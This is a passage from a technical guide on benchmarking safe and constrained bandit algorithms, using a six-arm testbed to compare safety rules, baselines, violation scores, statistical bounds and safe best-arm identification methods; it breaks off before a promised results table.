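The figure of 550 is very close to the leading term of the lower bound for 50,000 rounds, which is 10.82/0.0201, or about 537. The published formula for γ would allow about 890 pulls, so the code may have used a smaller γ.

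The rule is a more likely explanation for the other result than a failure of caution, because Agrawal and Devanur's method is also doubly optimistic and it made more unsafe pulls than the pessimistic one. Chen and colleagues' algorithm treats each pull of arm 4 as a mistake, so it needs to identify the arm and drop it. Under the mixture rule, one pull of the harmless arm makes up for five pulls of arm 4, since the average cost of those six pulls is exactly 0.5, the limit in that test.

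The ranking of the two mixture methods also depends on the score. Agrawal and Devanur's method had more unsafe pulls but less regret, because each pull of arm 4 adds only 0.1 to regret as Chen and colleagues define it, while each pull of the harmless arm adds 0.6.

The rule would matter even more in the six-arm testbed. A perfect player under the mixture rule pulls E about 3,333 times, so a learner that came close to this would look far worse than one with 180 unsafe pulls. It makes sense to score each learner first under its own rule and then under the others.

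### Conservative bandits

Conservative bandits limit lost reward instead of harm. Wu and colleagues propose Conservative UCB, which works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper and a lower bound on each arm's mean reward.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper bound as the candidate.
3. Add up the lower bounds for all pulls so far, including the candidate's, and subtract the required share of what the default arm would have earned.
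4. Pull the candidate if the result is zero or more, and the default arm otherwise.

Wu and colleagues compare Conservative UCB with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which pulls only the default arm until it has saved enough reward to cover the worst loss that UCB might cause, and then runs UCB. In the worst case, BudgetFirst multiplies the regret by roughly 1/(α × r₀), where α is the share of reward that the learner may give up and r₀ is the default arm's mean reward. With F as the default and α at 0.1, this factor is 33. Conservative UCB only adds a penalty to the regret, and this penalty matters less as the run gets longer.

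Their simulations used a default arm with a mean reward of 0.5, a better arm at 0.6 and three worse arms at 0.4, with about 4,000 runs for each data point. In one series they fixed the length at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. In another they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the length.

Conservative UCB did worse as the floor became stricter, but in long runs with α at 0.1 it did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Not knowing the default arm's mean reward made relatively little difference. The results support the claim that a floor on reward reduces performance only slightly in the long run. They don't test safety in the sense used here, because the arms have no costs.

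Suppose F is the default arm in the six-arm testbed, α is 0.1 and the error probability is 1 in 10,000. Every other arm earns more than F, so exploration can't endanger the floor. The learner doesn't know this, and Wu and colleagues' simplest bounds allow for noise with a standard deviation of around 1, ten times that of arm A. By a rough calculation, the learner pulls F about 2,900 times to build up a surplus, and pulls E over 5,000 times once the surplus is large enough. It therefore gives up a lot of reward to be careful and still ends up on the unsafe arm.

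As a practical improvement, Wu and colleagues suggest pulling the arm with the highest lower bound instead of the default whenever the candidate is too risky. Here that would probably do more harm, because the replacement would often be E.

*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) applies the floor to each decision instead of the running total. An action counts as a violation if its mean reward is below a set share of a baseline policy's reward, so earlier successes don't offset a poor choice. This removes the averaging over time that makes Conservative UCB unsuitable for patients. The paper's method, Dri-MED, assigns each action a probability based on how likely it is to be the best, with a penalty for breaking the floor. It would not protect anyone from E, though, because E passes any floor based on F's reward.

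### High Probability Constrained UCB

Dragazis and Pacchiano propose the High Probability Constrained UCB algorithm for the observed-cost rule. It chooses a dose between 0 and 1 for each patient, and a known function g of the dose scales the benefit, the toxicity and the noise in both.

In each round, the learner divides past outcomes by g to put them on a common scale, then uses them to estimate how a patient's characteristics affect benefit and toxicity. From these estimates it finds the highest plausible toxicity at full dose for the current patient. It substitutes this figure for the unknown true mean in Dragazis and Pacchiano's safety condition, which sets the largest permitted dose. The learner gives that dose if the highest plausible benefit is positive, and no dose otherwise. For the first patient, it uses a dose that would be safe even if toxicity were as high as its assumptions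 allow.

The method relies on each dose giving information about the others, so it needs changes before it can run on separate arms. A direct adaptation would give the learner a fallback and require each arm's highest plausible mean cost, plus a safety margin of κ√(2 ln(1/δ)), to be within the threshold. κ bounds the noise, and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding the threshold.

This condition guarantees safety but can reject safe arms. If A's costs had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of being 0 or 1, A would be safe at a 10% tolerance. But with κ at 0.05, the formula gives 0.20 + 0.107, or 0.307, so the learner would never accept A, even given its exact mean. With the original 0-or-1 costs, not even F would pass, so it is better to compare an upper bound on each arm's harm rate directly with δ.

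Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with a baseline that limits only the expected cost, using five random seeds per setting and 10,000 rounds per run. Their algorithm's violation rate was 0.02%, or about two rounds per run. The baseline's violation rate fell from 23.9% at the lowest threshold to 13.2% at the highest.

As in Chen and colleagues' comparison, the rule accounts for much of the difference. A learner that keeps its expected cost exactly at the threshold obeys its own rule, but with symmetric noise its observed cost will exceed the threshold in half of its rounds.

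Their results also don't show how much reward was lost to the extra safety. They measure regret against an ideal player under the same strict rule, so the regret doesn't include the reward lost by adopting that rule. The main text doesn't give the value of δ for the table. If δ was near 5%, a rate of 0.02% would mean the learner was far more cautious than necessary.

### What each learner knows in advance

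Some of these methods start with much more information than others, and a comparison should make this clear:

| Learner | Rule it targets | What it knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-blind KL-UCB | None | Rewards lie between 0 and 1 |
| Doubly optimistic | Per-arm, soft form | The threshold; rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 |
| Thompson versions | Per-arm, soft form | The same, plus a starting Beta distribution for each arm |
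| Optimistic-pessimistic | Mixture | The threshold, a safe arm and usually its mean cost, bounds on the noise, the number of rounds |
| Safe-LUCB | Per-arm, strict form | The form of the safety limit, bounds on the noise and the parameters, a starting set of safe actions |
| Conservative UCB | Reward floor | The default arm and usually its mean reward, the permitted loss, a bound on the noise |
| High Probability Constrained UCB | Observed-cost | The threshold, the tolerance, the dose-response curve, bounds on the noise, the parameters and the patients' characteristics |

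The simplest way to make a comparison fairer is to give every learner the same information. In the six-arm testbed, a doubly optimistic learner that already knew F's mean reward and cost would have no reason to pull it, avoiding about 70 pulls and a loss of about 21. An optimistic-pessimistic learner that had to discover F's cost might spend most of the run doing so. Running each method with and without the extra information shows how much of its performance comes from the algorithm rather than the information.

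### Baselines that don't learn

An oracle is given the testbed's true parameters and, from the first round, plays the best policy the safety rule allows. A testbed needs one oracle for each safety rule. Dragazis and Pacchiano give a baseline of this kind the true reward and cost parameters in a test based on battery data, where the current is the dose, the change in voltage is the reward and the temperature is the cost.

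The opposite baseline always pulls the fallback arm. A learner that earns no more reward than this baseline has gained nothing from exploring. Random play is also worth including because it shows how much reward an algorithm can collect on a given testbed without learning.

| Baseline | Expected reward in 10,000 rounds | Expected pulls of E | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, per-arm rule | 6,000 | 0 | 0.200 |
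| Oracle, mixture rule | 6,667 | 3,333 | 0.300 |
| Always F | 3,000 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Random play | 5,450 | 1,667 | 0.225 |

Random play earns about 91% as much as the per-arm oracle. Its average cost is well below the threshold of 0.30, so it satisfies the mixture rule in every round even though it pulls the unsafe arm one time in six. A high reward and an average cost within the limit therefore don't, alone, show that a learner did better than chance.

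Comparing a learner with a partial oracle, which is given the set of safe arms but has to learn their rewards, helps explain the learner's losses. The designer can build this oracle by running the cost-blind learner without E. It would still waste pulls on B, C, D and F, so most of the difference between it and the doubly optimistic learner would come from having to learn that E is unsafe.

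## Running the comparison and scoring it

The choice of score can determine what a comparison appears to show. In the six-arm testbed, the same record of 10,000 pulls can have a violation score of 0 or 5,000, depending on the formula. The designer should therefore choose the scores before seeing any results and keep enough data to calculate all of them.

### The run procedure

1. Write down the safety rule and the answer key.
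2. Tune every learner on instances that the final comparison leaves out.
3. For each run, shuffle the order of the arms and draw all the rewards and costs in advance.
4. Run every learner on those same outcomes.
5. Record the arm, the reward and the cost of every pull.
6. Calculate the scores, and report each average with an interval and a bad-case quantile.

Learners should be tuned on separate instances from the ones used for testing, because the best settings depend on the size of the gap, as Wolf's results for explore-then-commit show. Tuning on the test instance in effect gives the learner that information. Each learner should also get the same number of tuning attempts.

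Shuffling the arms removes the tie-breaking advantage that Wolf avoided by running both orders of two arms. Six arms have 720 orders, so picking one at random for each run is easier. A learner that needs a fallback must still be given F's new position.

To give every learner the same outcomes, the designer can prepare a list of 10,000 reward-cost pairs for each arm. A learner's first pull of E returns the first pair on E's list, its second pull returns the second, and so on. If E's list starts with four harmless pairs, which has a 6% chance, every learner faces the same misleading start.

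Sharing outcomes between learners makes differences between them easier to detect. Suppose two learners' regrets each have a standard deviation of 100 across runs. With separate outcomes, the difference between the regrets has a standard deviation of 141. If sharing outcomes gives the regrets a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation falls to 63, and the comparison needs only a fifth as many runs. The learner's own random choices should come from a separate random number generator.

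Wolf saved results only at checkpoints because a million rounds produce a lot of data. A run of 10,000 rounds is small enough to save every pull. If a learner randomizes its choice of arm, the designer should also save the probability of each arm in each round, because the mixture rule applies to those probabilities.

### Five scores

In these formulas, r* is again the best safe arm's mean reward, and the other symbols are those used for the safety rules.

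| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reward regret | Σₜ (r* − r(Aₜ)) |
| Unsafe plays | Number of rounds with c(Aₜ) > τ |
| Net excess cost | max(0, Σₜ (c(Aₜ) − τ)) |
| Uncredited excess cost | Σₜ max(0, c(Aₜ) − τ) |
| Observed exceedances | Number of rounds with Cₜ > τ |

Safe rounds offset unsafe ones in net excess cost but not in uncredited excess cost, where a safe round adds zero instead of a negative number. Only the last score uses the costs that occurred. The others use the true means set by the designer, so an unlucky outcome affects them only if it changes the learner's later choices.

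The table below gives the expected scores in the six-arm testbed. The last row uses the estimated pulls for Chen and colleagues' doubly optimistic learner.

| Play over 10,000 rounds | Reward regret | Unsafe plays | Net excess | Uncredited excess | Observed exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Always F | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Half E, half F | 500 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,750 |
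| Two thirds A, one third E | −667 | 3,333 | 0 | 667 | 3,000 |
| Always E | −2,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Doubly optimistic | 130 | 180 | 0 | 36 | 2,040 |

The learner that splits its pulls evenly between E and F exceeds the threshold by 0.20 on each pull of E and falls 0.25 below it on each pull of F. Over the run, the 1,250 credit from F more than offsets the 1,000 excess from E, so the net excess is zero even though half of all pulls are unsafe. Without the credit, the excess is 1,000.

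The learner's regret of 500 also understates its losses. F earns 1,500 less than A, but E earns 1,000 more than A, which offsets two thirds of the loss. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning with cost limits, calls this kind of offsetting "error cancellations". It also defines a stricter regret that ignores any gain over the best safe policy, under which the learner's regret would be 1,500.

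### When safe rounds cancel unsafe ones

Two methods can swap ranks depending on whether the score allows cancellation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) compares two versions of a method that penalises cost, raising the penalty when the learner breaks the limit and lowering it when the learner is below the limit. One is the standard version, and the other adds a regularisation term to steady the learning. The standard version kept swinging between safe and unsafe behaviour. It did better than the regularised version on the scores that allow cancellation, but worse on the strict ones. Increasing the learning rate made the swings faster but not smaller.

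*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) gives a bound that helps interpret negative regret. A learner can beat the best permitted mixture only in rounds when its expected cost is over the limit, and the gain is at most the excess multiplied by the price of harm. In the six-arm testbed that price is 0.667. Arm E exceeds the limit by 0.20, so it can gain at most 0.133, which is the difference between its mean reward of 0.80 and the best mixture's 0.667. If a learner finishes 400 ahead of the best mixture, its total excess, with no credit for rounds under the limit, must be at least 600.

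Net excess also doesn't depend on when the harm occurs. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses the largest total excess over any stretch of consecutive rounds, which does depend on timing. If the excess alternates between −1 and +1 over an even number of rounds, the net total is 0, the worst stretch totals 1, and the uncredited total is half the number of rounds.

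To calculate the worst stretch, the designer keeps a running total of cost minus threshold, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and records the highest value it reaches. In the six-arm testbed, a learner that alternates between E and F has a worst stretch of 0.20. If it plays E for 5,000 rounds and then F for 5,000, the worst stretch is 1,000, although the net excess is still zero.

Aggarwal interprets the result as the size of the reserve needed to cover overspending. A battery is a good example because it recharges in quiet periods but never beyond its capacity. The score suits energy and money, but Aggarwal says it is unsuitable when even one unsafe action is unacceptable.

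These scores have no standard names. Aggarwal notes that several papers use CCV (cumulative constraint violation) for the uncredited total, but Aggarwal's own paper uses it for the net total. Two papers could therefore report CCVs of 1,000 and 0 for identical behaviour.

The uncredited score can be calculated from the arm the learner pulls or from its probabilities of pulling each arm. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities. With this method, a learner that tosses a coin between E and F in every round has an expected cost of 0.275 per round, so its excess is zero, but the excess would be 1,000 if the learner strictly alternated between them. Using the probabilities fits the mixture rule. For the per-arm rule, the designer has to use the arm pulled.

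### A test in which every method scored zero

Zhou and Ji measured violations by net excess cost, and every algorithm in their synthetic and light-sensor tests scored zero. In the light-sensor test, a learner could break the limit in half of all rounds and still score zero. The limit was a minimum set at half the highest reading, so each round at the brightest sensor exceeded it by that same amount. Light readings can't be negative, so no round could fall short by more than that, and each round at the brightest sensor could offset at least one violation.

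Zhou and Ji instead counted the rounds that broke the limit. In the synthetic test, none of their own algorithms broke it more than five times in 10,000 rounds. On the light sensors, the version that randomises the size of its confidence bonus averaged 38 violating rounds, while the version that uses a fixed formula had none. On financial data with more extreme noise, the randomised version did better, averaging 21 violating rounds in 10,000 compared with 47 for the fixed formula.

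A count of rounds does not show how far the learner went over the limit, so Zhou and Ji also plotted the uncredited excess. They presented it as an extra, stronger measure, even though the original measure didn't distinguish between the algorithms in these tests.

### Unsafe plays and harmful outcomes

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) also counts every pull of an unsafe arm, whether or not the pull causes harm. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) call this kind of count the "handicap" in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*. Their algorithm collects evidence about each arm and discards an arm once the evidence that it is unsafe is strong enough.

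They prove that the handicap stays constant however long the run lasts. This is consistent with the earlier result that a learner which does well on every instance can't stop pulling E altogether, because their algorithm gives up some optimality by sometimes discarding a safe arm by mistake. If it discarded A, it would lose at least 0.03 in every later round. The count of unsafe plays doesn't include this loss, so the designer has to report regret as well.

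Observed exceedances can give a very different impression. The doubly optimistic learner has 2,040 of them in the six-arm testbed, about 1,390 from arm A and only 90 from arm E. Always playing arm F gives the lowest count of any policy, so a designer who judged learners by this count alone would reward them for never exploring.

The count makes more sense under the observed-cost rule, where Dragazis and Pacchiano allow each round's cost to exceed the threshold with probability δ. But it still depends partly on luck, since a learner that exactly meets a 5% tolerance in every round will exceed the threshold more than 500 times in about half of 10,000-round runs. The designer knows the cost distributions, so it is better to calculate each pull's probability of exceeding the threshold and count the rounds in which that probability was above δ.

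The data may not show whether a high cost reading was noise or a real violation of the limit. Aggarwal proves this with two problems that look identical to the learner. One has a fixed limit and noisy readings, while the other has exact readings and a limit that shifts at random each round. A learner that plays safe enough for the shifting limit loses reward under the fixed one. So no algorithm can guarantee that regret and uncredited excess both grow more slowly than the length of the run.

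That result doesn't apply to the six-arm testbed, because its arms never change and its designer defined safety by the mean. Under that definition, A's harmful outcomes are noise.

### The larger of two gaps

For each pull, Chen and colleagues' combined score adds the larger of the arm's reward gap and safety gap. In the six-arm testbed, each pull of arm E adds its safety gap of 0.20, and each pull of arm F adds its reward gap of 0.30.

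So each pull of the unsafe arm, E, adds less to the learner's score than a pull of the safe fallback, F. Over a full run, always playing E scores 2,000 and always playing F scores 3,000, where lower is better. Anyone who read this as a safety score would wrongly conclude that the learner that always plays E is safer, even though it does harm half the time.

The order also depends on the units. If the designer measured rewards on a scale half as large, F would add 0.15 per pull and E would still add 0.20. A designer who takes the larger of the two gaps is assuming that one unit of lost reward is as bad as one unit of excess cost. A designer who disagrees can multiply the safety gap by a weight, and any weight above 1.5 makes E worse than F.

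Chen and colleagues prefer this score to counting unsafe plays because the count can become very large when a safety gap is too small to detect in practice. If E's mean cost were 0.31, even a very good learner might make 5,000 unsafe plays in a run. Those plays would add only 50 to the combined score, which seems a fairer description of the harm.

This argument is good when the threshold is approximate and a small excess does only a little more harm. It is much weaker when the threshold itself matters, for example because it is a legal limit or exceeding it causes permanent injury. Unsafe plays are then the better score, provided the gaps are large enough for a learner to detect within the run, as E's gap of 0.20 easily is.

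A low combined score limits the number of unsafe plays only if the safety gaps are reasonably large. The doubly optimistic learner scores about 200, and each pull of E adds 0.20, so the learner made at most 1,000 unsafe plays, with an estimate of 180. If E's gap were 0.01, every pull in the run could be unsafe at the same score. A score of 200 could also come from 667 pulls of F and none of E. Reporting the unsafe plays separately removes this ambiguity.

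### Averages, intervals and bad runs

In Wolf's wide-gap scenario, the UCB-Improved algorithm had an average regret of 32,500. The total reward had a standard deviation of about 46,000 across runs, which suggests that hardly any run was close to the average. If about a third of the runs had settled on the worse arm and lost 100,000 each, while the others lost almost nothing, the average would be the same and the standard deviation would be about 47,000.

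A 95% interval for an average is roughly

average ± 2 × (standard deviation)/√(number of runs)

For 100 runs, this gives 32,500 ± 9,300. The interval shows how precisely the designer knows the average, but not how bad a single run can be. The designer needs a quantile for that, such as the regret that only the worst 5% of runs exceed, which would probably be close to 100,000 here.

Wolf's software reports these quantiles at 1%, 5% and 10%. With 100 runs, the 1% figure depends almost entirely on the worst run, so it could change a lot if someone repeated the study. Zhou and Ji used 50 runs, and the worst 5% of those is two or three runs. The worst 5% of Chen and colleagues' 500 runs would be 25, which is more reasonable. The spread across runs also matters for unsafe plays, because an average of 180 could mean about 180 in every run, or almost none in most runs and thousands in a few.

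If the designer draws instances from a template, the number of instances matters as well as the number of runs. A hundred runs on each of ten instances give a precise answer for those ten, but ten instances are a small sample of what the template can produce. The interval for the template should therefore use the ten instance averages, not the thousand runs.

### What no violations in 100 runs proves

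Suppose a learner completes 100 independent runs without a violation. If each run has probability p of containing a violation, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 2.95%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3%. A learner that violates the rule in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing all 100 without a violation.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

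| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the chance of a violating run |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound has to apply to runs because the run is the unit that the designer repeated. The rounds in a run are not independent. A learner that misjudges E early on may pull it thousands of times, while one that judges it correctly hardly pulls it again. Counting the million rounds in the 100 runs therefore doesn't justify a bound of three in a million.

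The designer also has to define a violating run. Under the mixture rule, it could be a run with at least one round in which the learner's expected cost is above the threshold. A learner with a guarantee of at most 5% violating runs passes the test if 100 runs produce no violations. For a 1% guarantee, 100 runs without a violation are too few to confirm it.

Under the soft per-arm rule, failing a learner for a single pull of E is a poor criterion, because nearly every useful learner would fail. A limit such as 300 unsafe plays makes more sense, as long as the designer sets it before looking at the results.

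### Replicable algorithms

Wolf fixed the random seeds so that anyone could rerun the code and get the same numbers. This works for any algorithm because the rewards are also the same each time. Rerunning the code this way is a good check on the software, but it doesn't show how the learner would behave if the same arms produced different rewards.

Bollini and colleagues study replicability as a property of the algorithm. They compare two runs on the same instance, with the same random numbers behind the learner's choices but fresh rewards and costs. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, its strategy in each round is the same in both runs. With ρ at 0.1, at least nine in ten pairs of runs should match in every round.

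Matching every pull is much harder than getting a similar average from new seeds. Ordinary UCB would probably fail, because slightly different rewards change which arm has the highest total, and a single different pull breaks the match.

Their algorithms avoid this by rounding. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells and replace each average with the midpoint of its cell. The grid's position is random but the same in both runs. If the cells are 0.1 wide and the two averages differ by 0.01, they fall in the same cell 90% of the time, and the learner then works with identical estimates.

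The algorithms also update their estimates only when some arm's pull count has doubled, so the runs have fewer chances to diverge. With six arms and 10,000 rounds, there are at most 84 updates.

The bounds on regret and uncredited excess grow roughly in proportion to 1/ρ, so making an algorithm more replicable by halving ρ, the chance of a mismatch, roughly doubles them. Bollini and colleagues point out that earlier work proved this dependence unavoidable for regret. They say replicability has almost no effect on how regret grows with the number of rounds, since the rate is about the same as for ordinary algorithms.

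The constants in the published formulas are too large for practical tests. On the six-arm testbed, with ρ at 0.1 and an error probability of 0.01, the algorithm for soft constraints would need about 16 billion pulls of an arm before the margin of error on its mean cost fell below 1, which is the whole range of possible costs. A practical test would have to use far smaller margins than the formulas give, and the proof doesn't cover those.

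Replicability is also separate from safety, since a learner that always pulls E is perfectly replicable. To measure replicability, the designer keeps the learner's seed, draws new outcomes and counts how many pairs of runs match. The 3% bound applies here too, so 100 independent pairs without a mismatch would support a ρ of 0.03 but not 0.01.

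## Testing algorithms that must name the best safe arm

Regret measures a learner's performance over every round it plays, but many trials exist mainly to produce a recommendation. In these trials, the learner pulls arms until it has enough evidence, then stops and names the arm or mixture it estimates to be best. Researchers call this task pure exploration, or best-arm identification when the answer is a single arm.

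The usual goal, as stated in *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026), is to keep the probability of a wrong answer at or below δ while using as few pulls as possible on average. This is the fixed-confidence version. In the fixed-budget version, the designer sets the number of pulls in advance and the learner tries to make errors unlikely, as in the 36-patient trials that Aziz and colleagues simulated.

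A tester should report the average number of pulls and the share of runs that end in a wrong answer. If δ is 5%, about 60 runs without an error are enough to support the claim that the error rate is at most 5%. Separating the wrong answers by type also helps, because naming B loses 0.03 in every later round, while naming E makes half of all later pulls harmful. If harm during learning matters too, the tester should also report the number of unsafe pulls before stopping.

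### A safe answer and safe sampling

A learner can look for a safe arm without sampling only safe arms. A chemist who tests compounds on cells in a dish can try toxic ones freely, as long as the compound chosen in the end is safe, but a doctor who tests doses on patients has to consider the safety of every dose.

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, study the doctor's problem, in which the learner picks a drug and a dose in each round. Every dose must be safe, although the learner doesn't know the safe range in advance. In their simplest model, benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the dose. Their algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, keeps refining its estimate of each drug's safe range and eliminates drugs that can't be the best.

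As with Safe-LUCB, the learner can use low doses to learn about higher ones. Suppose each arm in the six-arm testbed had a dose between 0 and 1 that scaled its reward and its harm. E's highest safe dose would be 0.6, where its mean reward is 0.48, so A at full dose would still be the best safe choice. The learner could learn this without giving anyone an unsafe dose of E. In the actual testbed, E has no lower dose, so the learner can only look for a safe answer and count the harm done along the way.

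Most of the other work is closer to the chemist's problem. Cai and Kandasamy, whose method comes later in this section, don't score unsafe pulls. Das and Basu, who developed LATS and LAGEX, discourage and count unsafe sampling but don't prevent it. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Carlsson, Basu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner already knows the limits. It covers both the case where sampling has to respect them and the case where only the final answer does.

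### How a lower bound shows where to sample

Suppose a learner's estimates point to A as the best safe arm. Before it can stop, it has to rule out every set of means that would make another answer right. B might be slightly better than A, E might be safe, or A might be unsafe. Each pull gives evidence against some of these alternatives, and the one that is hardest to rule out determines when the learner can stop.

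The best way to divide the pulls is therefore the one that gives the most evidence against the hardest alternative. Let w(a) be arm a's share of the pulls, and let d(μₐ, λₐ) be the average evidence that one pull of a gives against an alternative λ when the true means are μ. Then

1/T = max over w of min over λ of Σₐ w(a) d(μₐ, λₐ)

and a learner with an error probability of at most δ needs at least T ln(1/(2.4δ)) pulls on average. Carlsson and colleagues prove a bound of this form for answers that may be mixtures.

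The same reasoning applies to the six-arm testbed under the per-arm rule. In the table, δ is 5% and rewards are assumed to be normally distributed with known standard deviations.

| Arm | Fewest pulls, on average | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | Every comparison of rewards uses A |
| B | 92 | Its mean reward is close to A's |
| C | 71 | Its rewards are noisy |
| D | 4 | It is clearly worse than A |
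| E | 24 | The learner has to show that it is unsafe |
| F | 1 | It is far worse than A |

The total is about 289 pulls. A learner that pulled all six arms equally often would need about 94 pulls of each, or 565 in total, to collect the same evidence, and would pull E four times as often. The more efficient plan happens to be safer here, although the bound counts only pulls, not harm.

Even an ideal plan includes about 12 harmful outcomes from E, far fewer than the roughly 90 expected from the doubly optimistic learner over 10,000 rounds. This is partly because an identification learner can stop as soon as it has ruled E out. A stricter error limit narrows the difference by raising the minimum number of pulls of E, to about 96 when δ is one in 10,000.

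A real learner doesn't have access to the true means, so it uses estimates. The Track-and-Stop method recalculates the best share of pulls for each arm after every pull, then pulls the arm furthest behind its share. It stops when the evidence against the alternative that is hardest to rule out passes a set level. Carlsson and colleagues adapt this method to known limits and also give a version based on a two-player game.

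### LATS and LAGEX

*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2026) extends the approach to limits that the learner has to estimate. The learner's answer is a mixture, as under the mixture rule. Each pull returns a reward and a noisy cost for every limit.

Das and Basu use three arms to show why estimating the limits is hard. The arms have mean rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the best permitted choice is to pull only the first arm, which exactly meets one of the limits. Changing that limit by 0.005 changes the best choice and raises the number of samples needed to around 40,000. If the change is to the first arm's cost, the new best choice gives about 1.6% of pulls to the second arm and lowers the average reward by only 0.003. The learner would be using thousands of samples to resolve a difference that hardly matters, so Das and Basu accept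 any permitted mixture of arms whose reward is within a tolerance r of the best.

Their first algorithm, LATS (Lagrangian Track and Stop), works as follows:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. Estimate the rewards and costs, and keep every mixture that would be within the limits under some plausible set of costs.
3. Find the best of these mixtures.
4. Calculate the shares of pulls that give the most evidence against the hardest alternative, using a price on each limit to account for shares that might break it.
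5. Pull the arm furthest behind its share.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the evidence is strong enough, then name the best mixture.

The prices in step 4 are Lagrange multipliers, like the price of harm used to check the answer key. LAGEX (Lagrangian Gamified Explorer) sets the shares through a two-player game instead of calculating the best ones, which avoids solving a difficult optimisation problem after every pull. Each round, one player adjusts the shares a little, and the other picks the alternative that those shares are worst at ruling out.

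Step 2 uses the lowest plausible costs, so early in a run the best remaining mixture may be unsafe. In the six-arm testbed, suppose these costs are 0.18 for A and 0.48 for E. A mixture with 40% E then looks acceptable, but its true cost is 0.32. The tolerance r applies to lost reward, not excess cost, so the learner has to keep sampling until this error is negligible.

As δ approaches zero, LAGEX needs no more samples than the lower bound that applies when the limits are known. The guaranteed bound for LATS is larger by a factor of about 1 + s, where s is the most room the best mixture leaves under any limit divided by the least. If the best mixture uses up a limit, as the mixture of A and E does, the least room is zero and the LATS guarantee gives no finite bound.

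### What the experiments with LAGEX found

Das and Basu set r at 0.01 and ran each experiment with 500 random seeds. The 2024 version of their paper, *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints*, lists the problems:

| Problem | Mean rewards | Limits | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven arms, hard | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Arms 1 to 3 get at most half; arms 4 and 5 get at most half | 0.01 |
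| Seven arms, easy | The same, but arm 3 is 1.3 | The same | 0.01 |
| Five arms, hard | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | Arms 1 and 2 get at most half; arms 3 and 4 get at most half | 0.1 |
| Five arms, easy | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.95, 0.8 | The same | 0.1 |
| Twelve films | 2.02 to 3.67 | Action gets at most 30%; drama and family get at least 30% each | 0.1 |

Among the algorithms that had to learn the limits, LAGEX needed the fewest samples. Das and Basu chart the medians on scales that run to 100,000 samples for the hard seven-arm problem and 3,000 for the easy one. Having to learn the limits increased the number of samples only a little on the hard problem but noticeably more on the easy one. Das and Basu could not distinguish LATS from uniform sampling on the film data, and both LATS and LAGEX were only slightly better than uniform sampling on the hard five-arm problem.

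The limits listed for the seven-arm problems don't fit these results. With those limits, the best mixture is half arm 1 and half arm 4 in both versions, and the hardest task is separating arm 4 from arm 5. Arm 3 hardly matters, so the two versions should be about equally difficult. Limits like those in the five-arm problems would fit better, because arm 3 would then belong to the best mixture and would be only just ahead of arm 4 in the hard version. The listed limits may be a misprint, so it would be worth checking the code before repeating the experiment.

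The experiments also stopped on less evidence than the proof requires. The proof's stopping threshold grows with the number of arms or limits, while the experiments used ln((1 + ln ln t)/δ), which is about 5.8 after 10,000 rounds with δ at 0.01. The guaranteed error rate therefore doesn't apply to these runs, and a repeat of the experiments should measure how often each algorithm is wrong.

Das and Basu also counted the rounds in which the sampling shares broke the true limits, and they describe LAGEX as the safest algorithm they compared. On the hard five-arm problem, LAGEX and LATS broke the limits about as rarely as uniform sampling. But uniform sampling always stays within both limits on this problem, because it gives each restricted pair of arms 40% of the pulls. A problem in which equal shares are unsafe would better test whether an algorithm learns to sample safely.

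### Separate tests for performance and safety

In all the methods so far, one pull reveals both reward and cost. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) instead has the learner pick an arm and one test to run on it, much as a laboratory can test a drug's potency, solubility and toxicity in separate experiments. Each arm has one mean for performance and one for each safety limit, and it is safe only if every safety mean is below the threshold of 0.5.

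One failed test is therefore enough to reject an arm, since good solubility can't make up for high toxicity. To approve an arm, the learner has to check every limit. When the noise has a variance of 1, the difficulty of each task is

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Show that an arm is unsafe | 1/(largest excess over the threshold)² |
| Show that an arm is safe | The sum of 1/(margin below the threshold)² over all limits |
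| Show that an arm is worse than the best safe arm | 1/(performance gap)² |

The learner can reject an arm that is both unsafe and worse than the best safe arm by proving whichever of the two is easier. To identify the best safe arm, it must prove both that the arm is safe and that it beats the other safe arms. Adding up the difficulties for all the arms gives a total H, and Cai and Kandasamy prove that the learner needs at least 2H ln(1/(2.4δ)) tests on average.

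Their algorithm tests the performance of two arms at a time: the one with the best observed performance and the rival with the highest plausible performance. It also runs one safety test on each of these arms that it hasn't yet shown to be safe, choosing the limit that the arm seems most likely to fail. It rejects an arm when the lowest plausible value for any safety mean is above 0.5, or when the arm is clearly worse than one it has already approved. If it rejects every arm, it reports that none is safe.

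Cai and Kandasamy compared their algorithm with four other methods on three problems, each with five arms, three safety limits and δ at 0.1. The table gives the number of tests each method used relative to their algorithm, averaged over ten runs.

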